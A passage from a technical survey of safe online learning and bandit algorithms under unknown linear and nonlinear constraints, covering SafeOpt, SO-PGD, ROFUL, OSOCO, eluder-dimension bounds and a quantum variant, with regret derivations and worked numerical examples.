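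A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that specifies how strongly the values at two actions are correlated. Given the readings so far, it yields a predicted value and a standard deviation at every action. SafeOpt's intervals are the prediction plus or minus $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations. With a linear kernel, the standard deviation is $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ up to a constant factor, so the least-squares intervals are a special case.

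The learner begins with a seed set of safe actions. It certifies a new action if the lower end of the interval at some certified action is high enough that $f$, whose steepness it can bound, cannot fall below $h$ between the two. In each round it then plays the most uncertain action among those that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the certified set. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every action played is safe and the learner eventually finds an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach. It may never reach a better region on the far side of an unsafe gap. The result limits the number of measurements the search takes but does not bound regret, and the learner chooses the most uncertain candidate even when another would give more reward.

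The safety proof requires a large enough $\beta_t$, and Sui and colleagues prescribe $2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds a measure of the function's complexity and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings can give about it. Even with $\gamma_t = 1$ and $B$ left out, the interval at round 100 with $\delta = 0.1$ extends more than 300 standard deviations each way. Intervals that wide allow little exploration. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of had used a heuristic instead, which voids the guarantee. Newer bounds that the learner can compute from its own data partly solve this problem, but $B$ remains an obstacle because practitioners can rarely derive it from what they know about a real system. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose a variant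 whose safety relies on a bound on the function's steepness instead of on $B$.

### Sample counts for a fixed objective

Linear constraints make the bounds far easier to use and avoid SafeOpt's grid of actions, whose size grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019), the learner minimizes one fixed convex function. It observes exact gradients of this function and noisy values of $Ax - b$, where both $A$ and $b$ are unknown.

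Their method is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which uses no projections. At each step it finds the point of the permitted set furthest downhill, usually a corner, and moves part of the way toward it. The safe version first takes repeated readings at $2d$ points, a small distance from the current action along each axis, and refits the constraints to all the data. It then moves toward the best corner of the *estimated* set.

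That corner may well be unsafe. The learner stays safe because in step $t$ it covers only a fraction $1/(t+2)$ of the way. If the corner lay exactly on the true limit, the learner would keep a share $(t+1)/(t+2)$ of its current distance to the limit at each step, and after $t$ steps about $1/t$ of its original slack would remain. The error of the fit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ readings, so $N$ has to grow like $t^2$ for the error to stay below the remaining distance. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, and hence about $1/\varepsilon^2$ readings. With the dependence on dimension included, the count is $d^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms. (The readings may fall slightly outside the safe set. If that is unacceptable, the learner can tighten the constraints by a matching amount.)

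Fereydounian, Shen and colleagues (*Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints*, 2020) kept this scheme, improved the analysis and extended it to non-convex objectives. For these, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the learner is from a point where no permitted direction leads downhill. The table compares the two papers, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Objective | Gradients | Method | Gradient evaluations | Noisy constraint readings |
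|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | exact | Usmanova and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon$ | $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Convex | exact | Fereydounian and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Convex | noisy | Usmanova and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Convex | noisy | Fereydounian and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Not convex | exact | Fereydounian and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
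| Not convex | noisy | Fereydounian and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ |

With exact gradients, the 2020 method is better by a factor of $d$. When gradients are noisy, it needs fewer of them but many more constraint readings once $\varepsilon$ is small. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formulas give $10^{10}$ constraint readings, compared with $10^7$ for the other method. The better choice depends on whether the objective or the constraint is harder to measure.

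The improvement rests on a geometric fact about shrinking the safe set. If every wall of the set moves inward, so that $a_i^\top x \le b_i$ becomes $a_i^\top x \le b_i - \tau$, then every action in the original set is within $\sqrt{d}\,\tau/\rho$ of the shrunken set. The constant $\rho$ depends on the angles at which the walls meet and on the lengths of the vectors $a_i$. It is small when the set has a sharp corner, because a sharp corner moves further inward than the walls do.

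Usmanova and colleagues also tried taking all the measurements first and optimizing afterwards, with the same budget of 5,500 readings and 15 steps as their own method. This located the constraints less accurately and reached a worse objective value. They show only one run, but their explanation agrees with the scalar example. They say their own method takes its readings along the path toward the optimum, where readings are more informative than they are near the start.

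Sample counts treat each constraint reading as a separate query and ignore the loss the learner suffers at the action where it takes the reading. In online learning, however, every reading uses up a round.

### Inferring the constraint from the losses

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, proved a regret bound for a feedback model that is easy to confuse with noisy constraint values. They study a linear bandit with expected loss $\mu^\top x$, where $\mu$ is a fixed unknown vector, and constraint $\mu^\top B x \le c$, where $B$ and $c$ are known. The learner observes only the noisy loss of the action it played, never the constraint's value, but it can still learn the constraint because the loss depends on the same $\mu$.

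The Safe-LUCB algorithm has two phases. The learner first plays random actions with $\|Bx\| \le c/S$, where $S$ bounds the length of $\mu$. These actions are safe whatever $\mu$ is. The learner then builds a confidence set for $\mu$ from the losses, computes the pessimistic set, and plays the action in that set whose loss could be lowest.

The learner cannot rely on the second phase alone, because playing $x$ reveals $\mu^\top x$, while the safety of $x$ depends on $\mu^\top Bx$. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the matrix $B$ is a rotation by a right angle. A learner that moves along the first axis then measures the first component of $\mu$, but whether it is near the limit depends on the second, so it could repeat the action forever without finding out. Random exploration avoids this problem by measuring $\mu$ in all directions.

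How long exploration must last depends on the slack at the best safe action $x^*$, $\Delta = c - \mu^\top B x^*$, which is separate from the slack at the baseline action. If the learner knows a positive lower bound on $\Delta$, then on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ exploration rounds are enough to ensure that $x^*$ is in the pessimistic set in all later rounds. The algorithm's regret is then of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, as for an ordinary linear bandit. If $\Delta$ is zero or unknown, Amani and colleagues prove regret of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms.

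A positive $\Delta$ means that the safety constraint is not binding at the optimum. This is the easier case, but it cannot be taken for granted. For example, a power grid that runs most cheaply at full line capacity has $\Delta = 0$. Amani and colleagues suggest estimating $\Delta$ during exploration and ending exploration early if it is large, which helped in their simulations but comes with no better regret bound. They left open whether any algorithm can improve on $T^{2/3}$ regret when $\Delta = 0$.

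### Linear bandits that see the constraint

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) studied a different model, in which the constraint has its own parameter vector and the learner receives a noisy constraint value with each loss. The uncertainty about the constraint at $x$ is then $\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, and playing $x$ reduces it. The algorithm has no separate exploration phase, and its regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, even if the constraint is tight at the optimum.

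In each round the learner draws a random reward vector near its current estimate and plays the action in the pessimistic set that would be best if the draw were correct. This is Thompson sampling restricted to certified actions. The pessimistic set may not contain the true optimum, and then ordinary draws would rarely make any permitted action look as good as the optimum. The standard proof fails because it needs draws that do so regularly. Moradipari and colleagues restore the proof by widening the spread of the draws by a factor of $1 + 2LS/C$, where $C$ is the constraint's limit and $S$ bounds the length of both unknown vectors. $C$ is also the slack at their baseline action, the origin.

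In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) proved a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{T}/(\tau - c_0)$, where $\tau$ is the limit on cost and $c_0$ is the cost of a known safe action. Their algorithm is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs, and it widens the confidence set for the reward by a factor of $1 + 2/(\tau - c_0)$. The correction is the same as in Thompson sampling. With $L = S = 1$ in the earlier formula and a slack $\tau - c_0$ of 0.1, both factors equal 21. A learner whose known safe action is close to the limit therefore has to be much more optimistic to move away from that action, and its regret bound is larger.

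Their safety guarantee limits only the expected cost. In each round, the learner chooses a probability distribution over actions, and the expected cost under it must be at most $\tau$. The learner may therefore toss a fair coin between an action of cost 0 and one of cost $2\tau$, which means playing at twice the limit half the time. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) note in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* that the approach also works when every played action must satisfy the constraint, with regret still of order $d\sqrt{T}$.

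Both algorithms rely on the rewards coming from one fixed vector. Optimism about that vector leads the learner to actions that are either good or informative. If an adversary chooses the losses, there is no fixed vector to be optimistic about. The adversary might choose losses that keep the learner near the baseline for half the game, where it learns almost nothing about the limit, and then reverse them.

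### Exploring first, then descending

In 2021, Chaudhary and Kalathil introduced safe online projected gradient descent (SO-PGD), an algorithm for adversarial convex losses. The learner sees the gradient of each loss and a noisy value of each constraint. They describe it as the first method in online convex optimization to keep every round safe under unknown constraints and have a regret bound. To handle uninformative losses, the algorithm ignores the losses for some rounds.

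For the first $T_0$ rounds the learner plays random actions around the baseline action $x^s$,

$$x_t = (1-\gamma)\,x^s + \gamma\,\zeta_t ,$$

where $\zeta_t$ is a random vector with mean zero, length at most 1 and equal variance $\sigma_\zeta^2$ in every direction. The randomness is essential, since repeating $x^s$ would only reveal $Ax^s$, which the learner already knows. A perturbation of this size raises a constraint value by at most $\gamma L_A$, so they set $\gamma = \Delta^s/L_A$, where $\Delta^s$ is the slack at the baseline. In the scalar example, with the baseline at 0, this gives $0.5/5 = 0.1$, the same safe range as before. (The argument needs $a_i^\top x^s$ to be nonnegative. Where it is negative, shrinking $x^s$ toward the origin uses up some slack too, and $\gamma$ may have to be smaller.)

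At the end of this phase, the learner fits $A$ by least squares and computes the pessimistic set. For the remaining rounds, it runs ordinary online gradient descent, using that set in place of the unknown safe set. The actions it takes in these rounds are all safe as long as the confidence set contains the true $A$.

The regret has three sources. Write $G$ for the steepest slope of the losses and $L$ for the largest length of an action.

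- Exploration costs at most $2LG$ per round, so at most $2LG\,T_0$ in total.
- Gradient descent costs at most $2LG\sqrt{T}$ compared with a fixed action in the pessimistic set, as it would with any known set.
- The best safe action may lie outside the pessimistic set. Random exploration makes $V_{T_0}$ grow in proportion to $T_0$ in every direction, so the error bound is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T_0}$ at every action. By the shrunken-set argument of Fereydounian and colleagues, the pessimistic set then contains an action within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{T_0}$ of the best safe one. Over the rest of the game this gap costs order $T/\sqrt{T_0}$.

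With $T_0 = T^{\alpha}$, exploration adds regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ and the gap adds regret of order $T^{1-\alpha/2}$. Increasing $\alpha$ raises the first term and lowers the second, so their sum has the smallest order when $\alpha = 1 - \alpha/2$, which gives $\alpha = 2/3$. The $\sqrt{T}$ term is of lower order, so the total regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

In the scalar example, let the loss be $-x$ in all 10,000 rounds. The learner explores at action 0.1, then plays the largest action it can certify as safe, using the same margin of four standard errors as before. Each exploration round incurs 0.4 more loss than playing the best safe action, 0.5.

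| Exploration rounds | Cost of exploring | Shortfall in each later round | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.143 | about 1,450 |
| 464 (which is $T^{2/3}$) | 186 | 0.078 | about 930 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.027 | about 2,130 |

For comparison, the cautious learner that knew the slope and had only $\theta$ to estimate had a regret of about 121.

Chaudhary and Kalathil simulated the algorithm in two dimensions for a million rounds, 10,000 of them for exploration. All the actions they plot lie inside the safe set. For linear losses, regret divided by $t^{2/3}$ settled near 20, which corresponds to a total regret of about 200,000, or 0.2 per round. For quadratic losses, the ratio settled near 4.

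The guarantee also holds only for long games when the baseline's slack $\Delta^s$ is small, because the learner has to take smaller exploratory steps and needs a more accurate fit to certify even points near the baseline. The shortest game the theorem covers grows like $1/(\Delta^s)^6$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the slack makes it about 64 times as long.

SO-PGD fits $A$ only once and ignores the readings that arrive during gradient descent. In the scalar example with 464 exploration rounds, it discards 9,536 readings taken at action 0.42, each giving as much information about $A$ as roughly 18 readings at 0.1. Amani and colleagues obtained their $\sqrt{T}$ rate from known slack at the optimum, but that does not help here because the best action depends on losses the adversary has not yet chosen. Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether a learner could do better than $T^{2/3}$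 without further assumptions. Methods from 2023 onward do so by dropping the separate exploration phase.

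## Square-root regret from noisy values, 2023 to 2026

Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether a learner could achieve regret better than $T^{2/3}$ with noisy values of linear constraints. In 2024, two groups proved at about the same time that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is possible, up to logarithmic factors, with every round still safe. Hutchinson and colleagues did it with an algorithm called OSOCO (optimistically safe online convex optimization), which uses the same signal and assumptions as SO-PGD. Sridharan and Yoo obtained it as a special case of a more general result. The $T^{2/3}$ rate therefore came from SO-PGD's separate exploration phase, not from the signal. The newer algorithms explore while they minimize the losses.

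### A direction first, then a distance

The central idea appeared in 2023, for the safe linear bandits of the previous section. The reward of an action $x$ is $\theta^\top x$ for a fixed unknown vector $\theta$, and the learner sees a noisy reward and a noisy constraint value after each play. With a single constraint $a^\top x \le b$, where $a$ is unknown and $b$ is known, the baseline action is the origin, which has slack $b$.

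In *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, Hutchinson and colleagues split the choice of an action into a direction from the origin and a distance along it. If the best safe action has a positive reward, it must lie as far out in its direction as the constraint and the action set allow, because the reward grows with distance. So the hard part is finding a good direction.

Their algorithm, ROFUL, uses the optimistic set to pick the direction and the pessimistic set to pick the distance. The pessimistic set $\mathcal{P}_t$ from the previous section contains every action for which the predicted constraint value plus the error bound is at most $b$. The optimistic set $\mathcal{O}_t$ contains every action for which the prediction minus the error bound is at most $b$.

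In each round the learner takes three steps.

1. It chooses a target $\tilde x_t$ in $\mathcal{O}_t$, the one whose reward could be highest given the data.
2. It finds the largest factor $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1 for which $\gamma_t \tilde x_t$ lies in $\mathcal{P}_t$.
3. It plays $x_t = \gamma_t \tilde x_t$.

(If $S$ bounds the length of $a$, any action of length at most $b/S$ is safe whatever $a$ is, so the learner never shrinks a target below that length.)

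The earlier algorithms of Moradipari and colleagues and of Pacchiano and colleagues choose directly from the pessimistic set, so they have to widen the confidence set for the reward. ROFUL does not need this widening because it picks its targets from the optimistic set, which contains the optimum with high probability. Its regret bound, of order $d\sqrt{T}/b$ up to logarithmic factors, is no better than that of Pacchiano and colleagues, but ROFUL performed better in simulations when the constraint was not very restrictive.

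If every safe action outside the best direction earns at least $\Delta$ less than the optimum, ROFUL picks a wrong direction in at most about $d^2/(b\Delta)^2$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A variant that knows $\Delta$ then chooses actions along a single line, and its regret is of order $d^2/\Delta + \sqrt{T}$. The $\sqrt{T}$ remains because the learner still has to locate the safety limit on that line from noisy values. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) shows that, because the constraints are unknown, regret or safety violations of order $\sqrt{T}$ are unavoidable even in some instances that look easy.

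### What shrinking costs, and what it reveals

Shrinking an action by a factor $\gamma$ also multiplies its predicted constraint value and the error bound by $\gamma$. Let $p$ be the prediction at the target and $w$ the error bound there. The target is in the optimistic set, so $p - w \le b$, and therefore $p + w \le b + 2w$. After shrinking, the worst case is $\gamma(p + w)$, which is at most $b$ whenever $\gamma \le b/(b+2w)$. The learner takes the largest factor it can certify, so

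$$\gamma \ge \frac{b}{b + 2w}, \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad 1 - \gamma \le \frac{2}{b}\,\gamma w .$$

The product $\gamma w$ is the error bound at the action the learner plays. If the learner has to shrink its target a lot, the constraint value at the action it plays must be uncertain, so it gains information by measuring the constraint there. If the constraint is already well estimated in that direction, $w$ is small and shrinking the target adds almost no regret.

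Projection, which would move the target to the nearest certified action, lacks this property. In an invented two-dimensional example, the actions are pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1$ between $-1$ and 1 and $x_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5, the limit is $b = 0.5$, and the true constraint vector is $(1, 0)$. The learner knows that $a_1 = 1$ but knows only that $a_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1. It can therefore certify exactly the actions with $x_1 + |x_2| \le 0.5$.

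If the loss is $-x_1 - x_2$ in every round, the target is the corner $(1, 0.5)$, which would be safe if $a_2$ were $-1$. The nearest certified action is $(0.5, 0)$, where the reading does not depend on $a_2$, so a learner that projects would play it forever. Its loss would be 0.5 higher per round than that of the best safe action, $(0.5, 0.5)$. A learner that shrinks the target instead plays $(1/3, 1/6)$, which has the same loss as $(0.5, 0)$ but gives a reading that depends on $a_2$. The learner therefore learns that $a_2$ is close to 0 and moves toward $(0.5, 0.5)$.

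### OSOCO and adversarial losses

With adversarial losses there is no fixed $\theta$ to be optimistic about. OSOCO keeps the shrinking step and leaves the choice of targets to an ordinary online-learning algorithm, which treats the optimistic set as its set of permitted actions. The regret then splits into two sums,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[f_t(x_t) - f_t(\tilde x_t)\bigr] + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[f_t(\tilde x_t) - f_t(u)\bigr].$$

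The right-hand sum is the regret of the targets against the best safe action $u$. Since $u$ lies in the optimistic set with high probability, the online-learning algorithm's guarantee bounds this sum. The left-hand sum is the extra loss from staying safe.

Write $G$ for the steepest slope of the losses and $D$ for the diameter of the action set. Shrinking the target costs at most $GD(1-\gamma_t)$ in round $t$, which by the inequality above is at most $(2GD/b)\,\beta_t \|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. It remains to add up the norms. Each reading at $x_t$ multiplies the determinant of the data matrix $V_t$ by $1 + \|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$, and over the whole game the determinant can grow only by a factor of order $T^d$. The norms therefore cannot stay large for long. Precisely,

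$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}} \le 2d \log\Bigl(1 + \frac{T}{\lambda d}\Bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \sqrt{2dT \log\Bigl(1 + \frac{T}{\lambda d}\Bigr)}$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Multiplying by $\beta_T$, which is of order $\sqrt{d \log T}$, gives a total of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms.

This argument holds however the targets are chosen, so the adversary's strategy from the previous section no longer works. While the losses favor the baseline, the targets lie near it, so the learner learns little about the limit but also loses little by shrinking. After the reversal, the targets move outward, and the learner loses more by shrinking but learns about the constraint in the same rounds.

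The optimistic set changes with every reading, but the online-learning algorithm needs a fixed set. OSOCO therefore runs in phases. It freezes both sets at the start of each phase until the determinant of $V_t$ has doubled, then refits the constraint and restarts the algorithm on the new optimistic set. The determinant measures how much the learner has found out across all directions combined. Doubling it cuts the volume of the confidence ellipsoid by a factor of about 1.4, so each restart follows a real improvement in the fit.

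The determinant's total growth limits how often it can double, so there are at most $4d \log T$ phases. If the online-learning algorithm has regret $C\sqrt{\tau}$ over $\tau$ rounds, splitting the game into $N$ phases gives total regret of at most $C\sqrt{NT}$, so the restarts increase the regret bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt{4d\log T}$. Freezing the sets also has little effect, because the old error bounds are at most twice the current ones until the determinant has doubled.

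With several constraints, the smallest slack $b_{\min}$ takes the place of $b$. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every action is safe and

$$R_T \le \frac{4DG}{b_{\min}}\,\beta_T \sqrt{3dT\log T} + C\sqrt{4dT\log T} + 2DG\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)} .$$

The last term covers the randomness in the choice of targets. With a good online-learning algorithm, $C$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithms, and the whole bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$.

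The constants are large, so the theorem is informative only for long games. One example has two dimensions, $G = 1$, $D = 2$, a slack of 0.5, a constraint vector of length at most 1, noise of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$. After 10,000 rounds, the first term of the bound alone is about 30,000, while regret in this setting cannot exceed 20,000.

The scalar example from the previous section, with the constraint $ax \le 0.5$ and the loss $-x$, gives a better idea of what the method can do. The target is always further out than the learner can certify, so the learner plays the largest certified action. Suppose it refits after every reading, with a margin of six standard errors, which is wide enough to hold throughout the 10,000 rounds. Its action starts at 0.1 and reaches about 0.43 after 100 rounds and 0.48 after 1,000, and its total regret is about 126. Exploring first gave a regret of about 930,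 even with a narrower margin. The learner that knew the slope and estimated only $\theta$ had a regret of 121, so not knowing the slope adds almost nothing here.

### A version that a computer can run

The optimistic set is usually not convex, because its definition subtracts a norm. In the two-dimensional case above, it contains $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ but not their midpoint, $(1, 0)$. Gradient descent needs a convex set, so OSOCO has to use a randomized algorithm that can handle nonconvex sets. One choice is Hedge, which gives every action on a finite grid a weight, lowers the weights of actions with high losses, and draws its next action with probability proportional to the weights. The grid has to be fine, and with $D = 2$, $G = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the paper's formula allows for 320,000 points in two dimensions and about $10^{31}$ in ten.

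Hutchinson and colleagues therefore give a version that needs less computation. The norm in the error bound is the length of the vector $V_t^{-1/2}x$, which is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the vector's largest coordinate in absolute value. They replace the norm with this upper bound. The largest coordinate can be any of the $d$ coordinates, with either sign, and the condition on $x$ is linear in each of these $2d$ cases. The enlarged optimistic set is thus a union of $2d$ convex pieces.

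The learner runs gradient descent separately in each piece and uses Hedge to choose which piece's action becomes the target. In ten dimensions, this takes 20 projections per round and avoids the infeasible grid. Because the error bound is looser, the learner shrinks its targets more, by up to a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, and the regret rises to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$.

### Constraints drawn at random

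The same algorithm for a fixed constraint also handles constraints $g_t(x) = A_t x - b_t$ drawn independently each round from one distribution, when the learner sees only the values $g_t(x_t)$ at the action it played. Each value equals the average constraint's value at $x_t$ plus a random deviation with mean zero, so the learner can treat the deviation as noise and fit the average constraint.

The guarantee is weaker because the constraint holds only in expectation, with $\mathbb{E}[g_t(x_t)] \le 0$ in every round. A learner that settles close to the average limit may break about half of the constraints drawn, and it cannot foresee which, since it sees each constraint's value only after acting. The expectation must also account for the small chance that the confidence set fails. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore tighten the limit by $b_{\min}/T$ and make the failure probability so small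 that the tightening outweighs the harm a failure could do on average. The tightening adds only a constant to the regret.

Unlike the method that Yu and colleagues analyzed in 2017, OSOCO doesn't need the constraint's gradient and has no expected violation in any round. But it requires linear constraints, and the learner must start with an action that is strictly safe on average and know that action's average constraint value.

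The paper compares the methods in a small simulation. The actions fill a disk of radius 1, and the loss is three times the squared distance to a random point with mean $(-0.5, -0.5)$. This mean lies outside the safe set, so the constraint matters. Over 30 trials, the method of Yu and colleagues had the lowest regret but broke the constraint substantially. With cautious parameters, its violations became very small but its regret became large. OSOCO had the next lowest regret, ahead of SO-PGD. It never broke the fixed constraint, and with random constraints it had no violation on average.

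The simulation is a weak test of how OSOCO handles noise. With the paper's settings, $\beta_t$ is about 2.9, and nearly all of that comes from the prior bound on the constraint's size, while the noise contributes about 0.05.

### Any signal that a regression method can learn from

Sridharan and Yoo study what the argument requires when the constraint is nonlinear. The action set can be arbitrary, and the learner knows a class $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate functions that contains the true constraint function $g$. The signal can be a noisy value or, through logistic regression, a random label.

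The signal has to be good enough for some online regression method to predict the constraint values. Let $\hat z_t$ be the method's prediction for round $t$. Sridharan and Yoo require that, with high probability,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(\hat z_t - g(x_t)\bigr)^2 \le E ,$$

for a known bound $E$, whatever actions the learner plays. For linear functions $E$ is of order $d \log T$, and for a finite class it is of order $\log|\mathcal{G}|$.

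The learner keeps every candidate function whose squared distances to the past predictions add up to at most $E$. An action is in the optimistic set if it is safe under at least one remaining candidate, and in the pessimistic set if it is safe under all of them. An online-learning algorithm picks a random target from the optimistic set, and a rule then converts the target into an action from the pessimistic set. For linear constraints, this rule shrinks the target.

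The width of an action is the largest disagreement among the remaining candidates about its constraint value. Sridharan and Yoo explain that a learner gains little information from an action with small width, because the candidates already nearly agree on its value. If the action is optimistic, it is also nearly safe, because its true constraint value can exceed the limit only slightly.

With probability at least $1 - 3\delta$, every action is safe and

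$$R_T \le \inf_{\kappa > 0}\Bigl\{\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\kappa(t) + \kappa \inf_{\alpha > 0}\Bigl(\alpha T + \frac{20\,E\,\dim(\mathcal{G}, \alpha)}{\alpha}\Bigr)\Bigr\} + R_{\mathrm{OL}} + \sqrt{2T \log(1/\delta)} .$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{OL}}$ is the regret of the online-learning algorithm when it knows the sets it may choose from. The terms in the braces come from not knowing the constraint, and the final square root again accounts for the random choice of actions.

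$\dim(\mathcal{G}, \alpha)$ is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the earlier values never settle the next one. More exactly, there must be a scale $\alpha' > \alpha$ such that, for every action in the sequence, two functions in $\mathcal{G}$ differ by more than $\alpha'$ at that action, although their squared differences on the earlier actions add up to at most $\alpha'^2$. Suppose there are $K$ actions and $K$ candidate functions, each of which marks a different action as unsafe. A learner could test $K-1$ actions without the earlier results ever determining the next, so the dimension is $K-1$. For linear functions it is of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, because values in $d$ independent directions determine the rest.

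The inner expression bounds the sum of the widths over the game. Rounds with width below $\alpha$ contribute at most $\alpha T$. Each wider round exposes disagreements among the candidates, and the eluder dimension and $E$ limit how often that can happen. Choosing the best $\alpha$ gives a total of order $\sqrt{E \dim(\mathcal{G},\alpha)\,T}$, which is $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms for linear functions.

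That leaves $V_\kappa(t)$, the cost of staying safe while learning (unrelated to the data matrix $V_t$). It is

$$V_\kappa(t) = \max_{\text{losses}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss of the safe action} - \text{loss of the target}\bigr] - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{width of the safe action}\bigr].$$

The number $\kappa$ is the extra loss the learner will accept for one unit of width. The information from the safe action justifies its extra loss at that rate exactly when $V_\kappa(t)$ is zero or negative.

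For linear constraints, shrinking keeps $V_\kappa(t)$ at or below zero when $\kappa$ is the losses' steepest slope times the longest action, divided by the slack $b$. This restates the inequality behind OSOCO and gives regret of order $(d/b)\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. With $m$ constraints, the bound grows by a factor of $m$. OSOCO's bound grows only logarithmically with $m$, so it is better when there are many constraints.

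For other classes, one must find a suitable conversion rule. Sridharan and Yoo define the best rule as the solution of an optimization problem, which in general takes a lot of computation to solve. The best $\kappa$ is also unknown in advance. Their learner can try about $\log \sqrt{T}$ powers of two as values of $\kappa$ and use a standard bandit algorithm to choose among them, which adds regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. Much of the general theory proves existence without constructing the online-learning algorithm it relies on, but for linear losses and linear constraints they give an explicit method based on gradient descent.

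If occasional violations are acceptable, the learner can skip the conversion and play the targets. Its regret is then $R_{\mathrm{OL}}$, and its summed violation is at most the bound on the sum of the widths. The same argument covers hard violation, because no single violation exceeds the width of the action. $V_\kappa$ disappears from both bounds, so it measures what per-round safety adds.

Both OSOCO and this method require full feedback on the losses. The online-learning algorithm uses the loss at the target, an action the learner may never have played. If the learner observed only $f_t(x_t)$, it would not know $f_t(\tilde x_t)$. ROFUL needs rewards only at the played action because they depend on one fixed vector, so a reward at $\gamma\tilde x$ also gives information about the reward at $\tilde x$. Sridharan and Yoo leave adversarial losses with bandit feedback on the loss to future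 work.

### When staying safe prevents learning

Sridharan and Yoo show that in the long run $V_\kappa$ reflects a limit on every safe algorithm, not just the proof technique. They consider a fixed loss function and noisy values with Gaussian errors. Suppose that for some $\kappa$ the average of $V_\kappa(t)$ stays above a positive constant $c$ as $T$ grows, whatever conversion rule the learner uses. Then every algorithm that keeps all rounds safe with high probability has regret of at least $cT$ on that problem.

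An example with two actions shows why. The baseline action has loss 1, the other action is safe and has loss 0, and the candidate functions place no relation between their constraint values. By playing the baseline repeatedly, the learner can find its constraint value to any accuracy, but this gives no information about the other action, so the learner cannot certify that the other action is safe. The width at the baseline shrinks to zero, so $V_\kappa(t)$ approaches the full loss difference of 1, however large $\kappa$ is.

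The general proof shows that every such problem contains a set of safe actions, like the one in the first section, that the learner cannot leave, even if it is told at the start that the whole set is safe. Every action in this set is worse than the best safe action by at least $c$.

The lower bound separates problems where safe learning is possible from those where it is impossible. It concerns only the limit, so it does not establish how large the regret must be after a given number of rounds, or whether the factor $d/b$ in the linear case is necessary.

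### The price of a small slack

All the $\sqrt{T}$ bounds in this section are inversely proportional to the slack. A baseline close to the limit leaves the learner little room for its early moves. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, November 2026) tests whether a more informative signal can make up for that, using an unusually strong one. Its learner can run the process behind the feedback as a reversible quantum circuit, forward or backward, before measuring anything. This would be possible if, for example, a quantum computer simulated the system that the learner is tuning.

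Quantum algorithms can estimate an average to accuracy $\varepsilon$ with about $1/\varepsilon$ runs of such a circuit, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ ordinary noisy samples. A learner's error after $n$ runs then falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Summed over 10,000 rounds, $1/\sqrt{n}$ comes to about 199 and $1/n$ to about 10.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues fits the constraints, chooses an optimistic target and shrinks it toward the baseline, much as ROFUL does. Its regret grows only as a power of $\log T$. If the learner measures the feedback immediately after each round, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is again unavoidable, even when the constraints play no role. The gain comes from the quantum feedback, since using a quantum computer to process ordinary readings does not help.

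Their bound still depends on the slack through the factor $1 + \Delta_0/\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the slack of the baseline action and $\Delta_0$ is the difference in reward between the best safe action and the baseline. Zhang and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable by considering two possible worlds. In their example, the learner chooses a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $z/2$. The baseline is $z = 0$, and the constraint value must not exceed 1/2.

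- In world A the constraint value is $1/2 - \Gamma$ for every $z$, so all actions are safe and $z = 1$ is the best.
- In world B it is $1/2 - \Gamma + 2\Gamma z$, so only actions up to $z = 1/2$ are safe.

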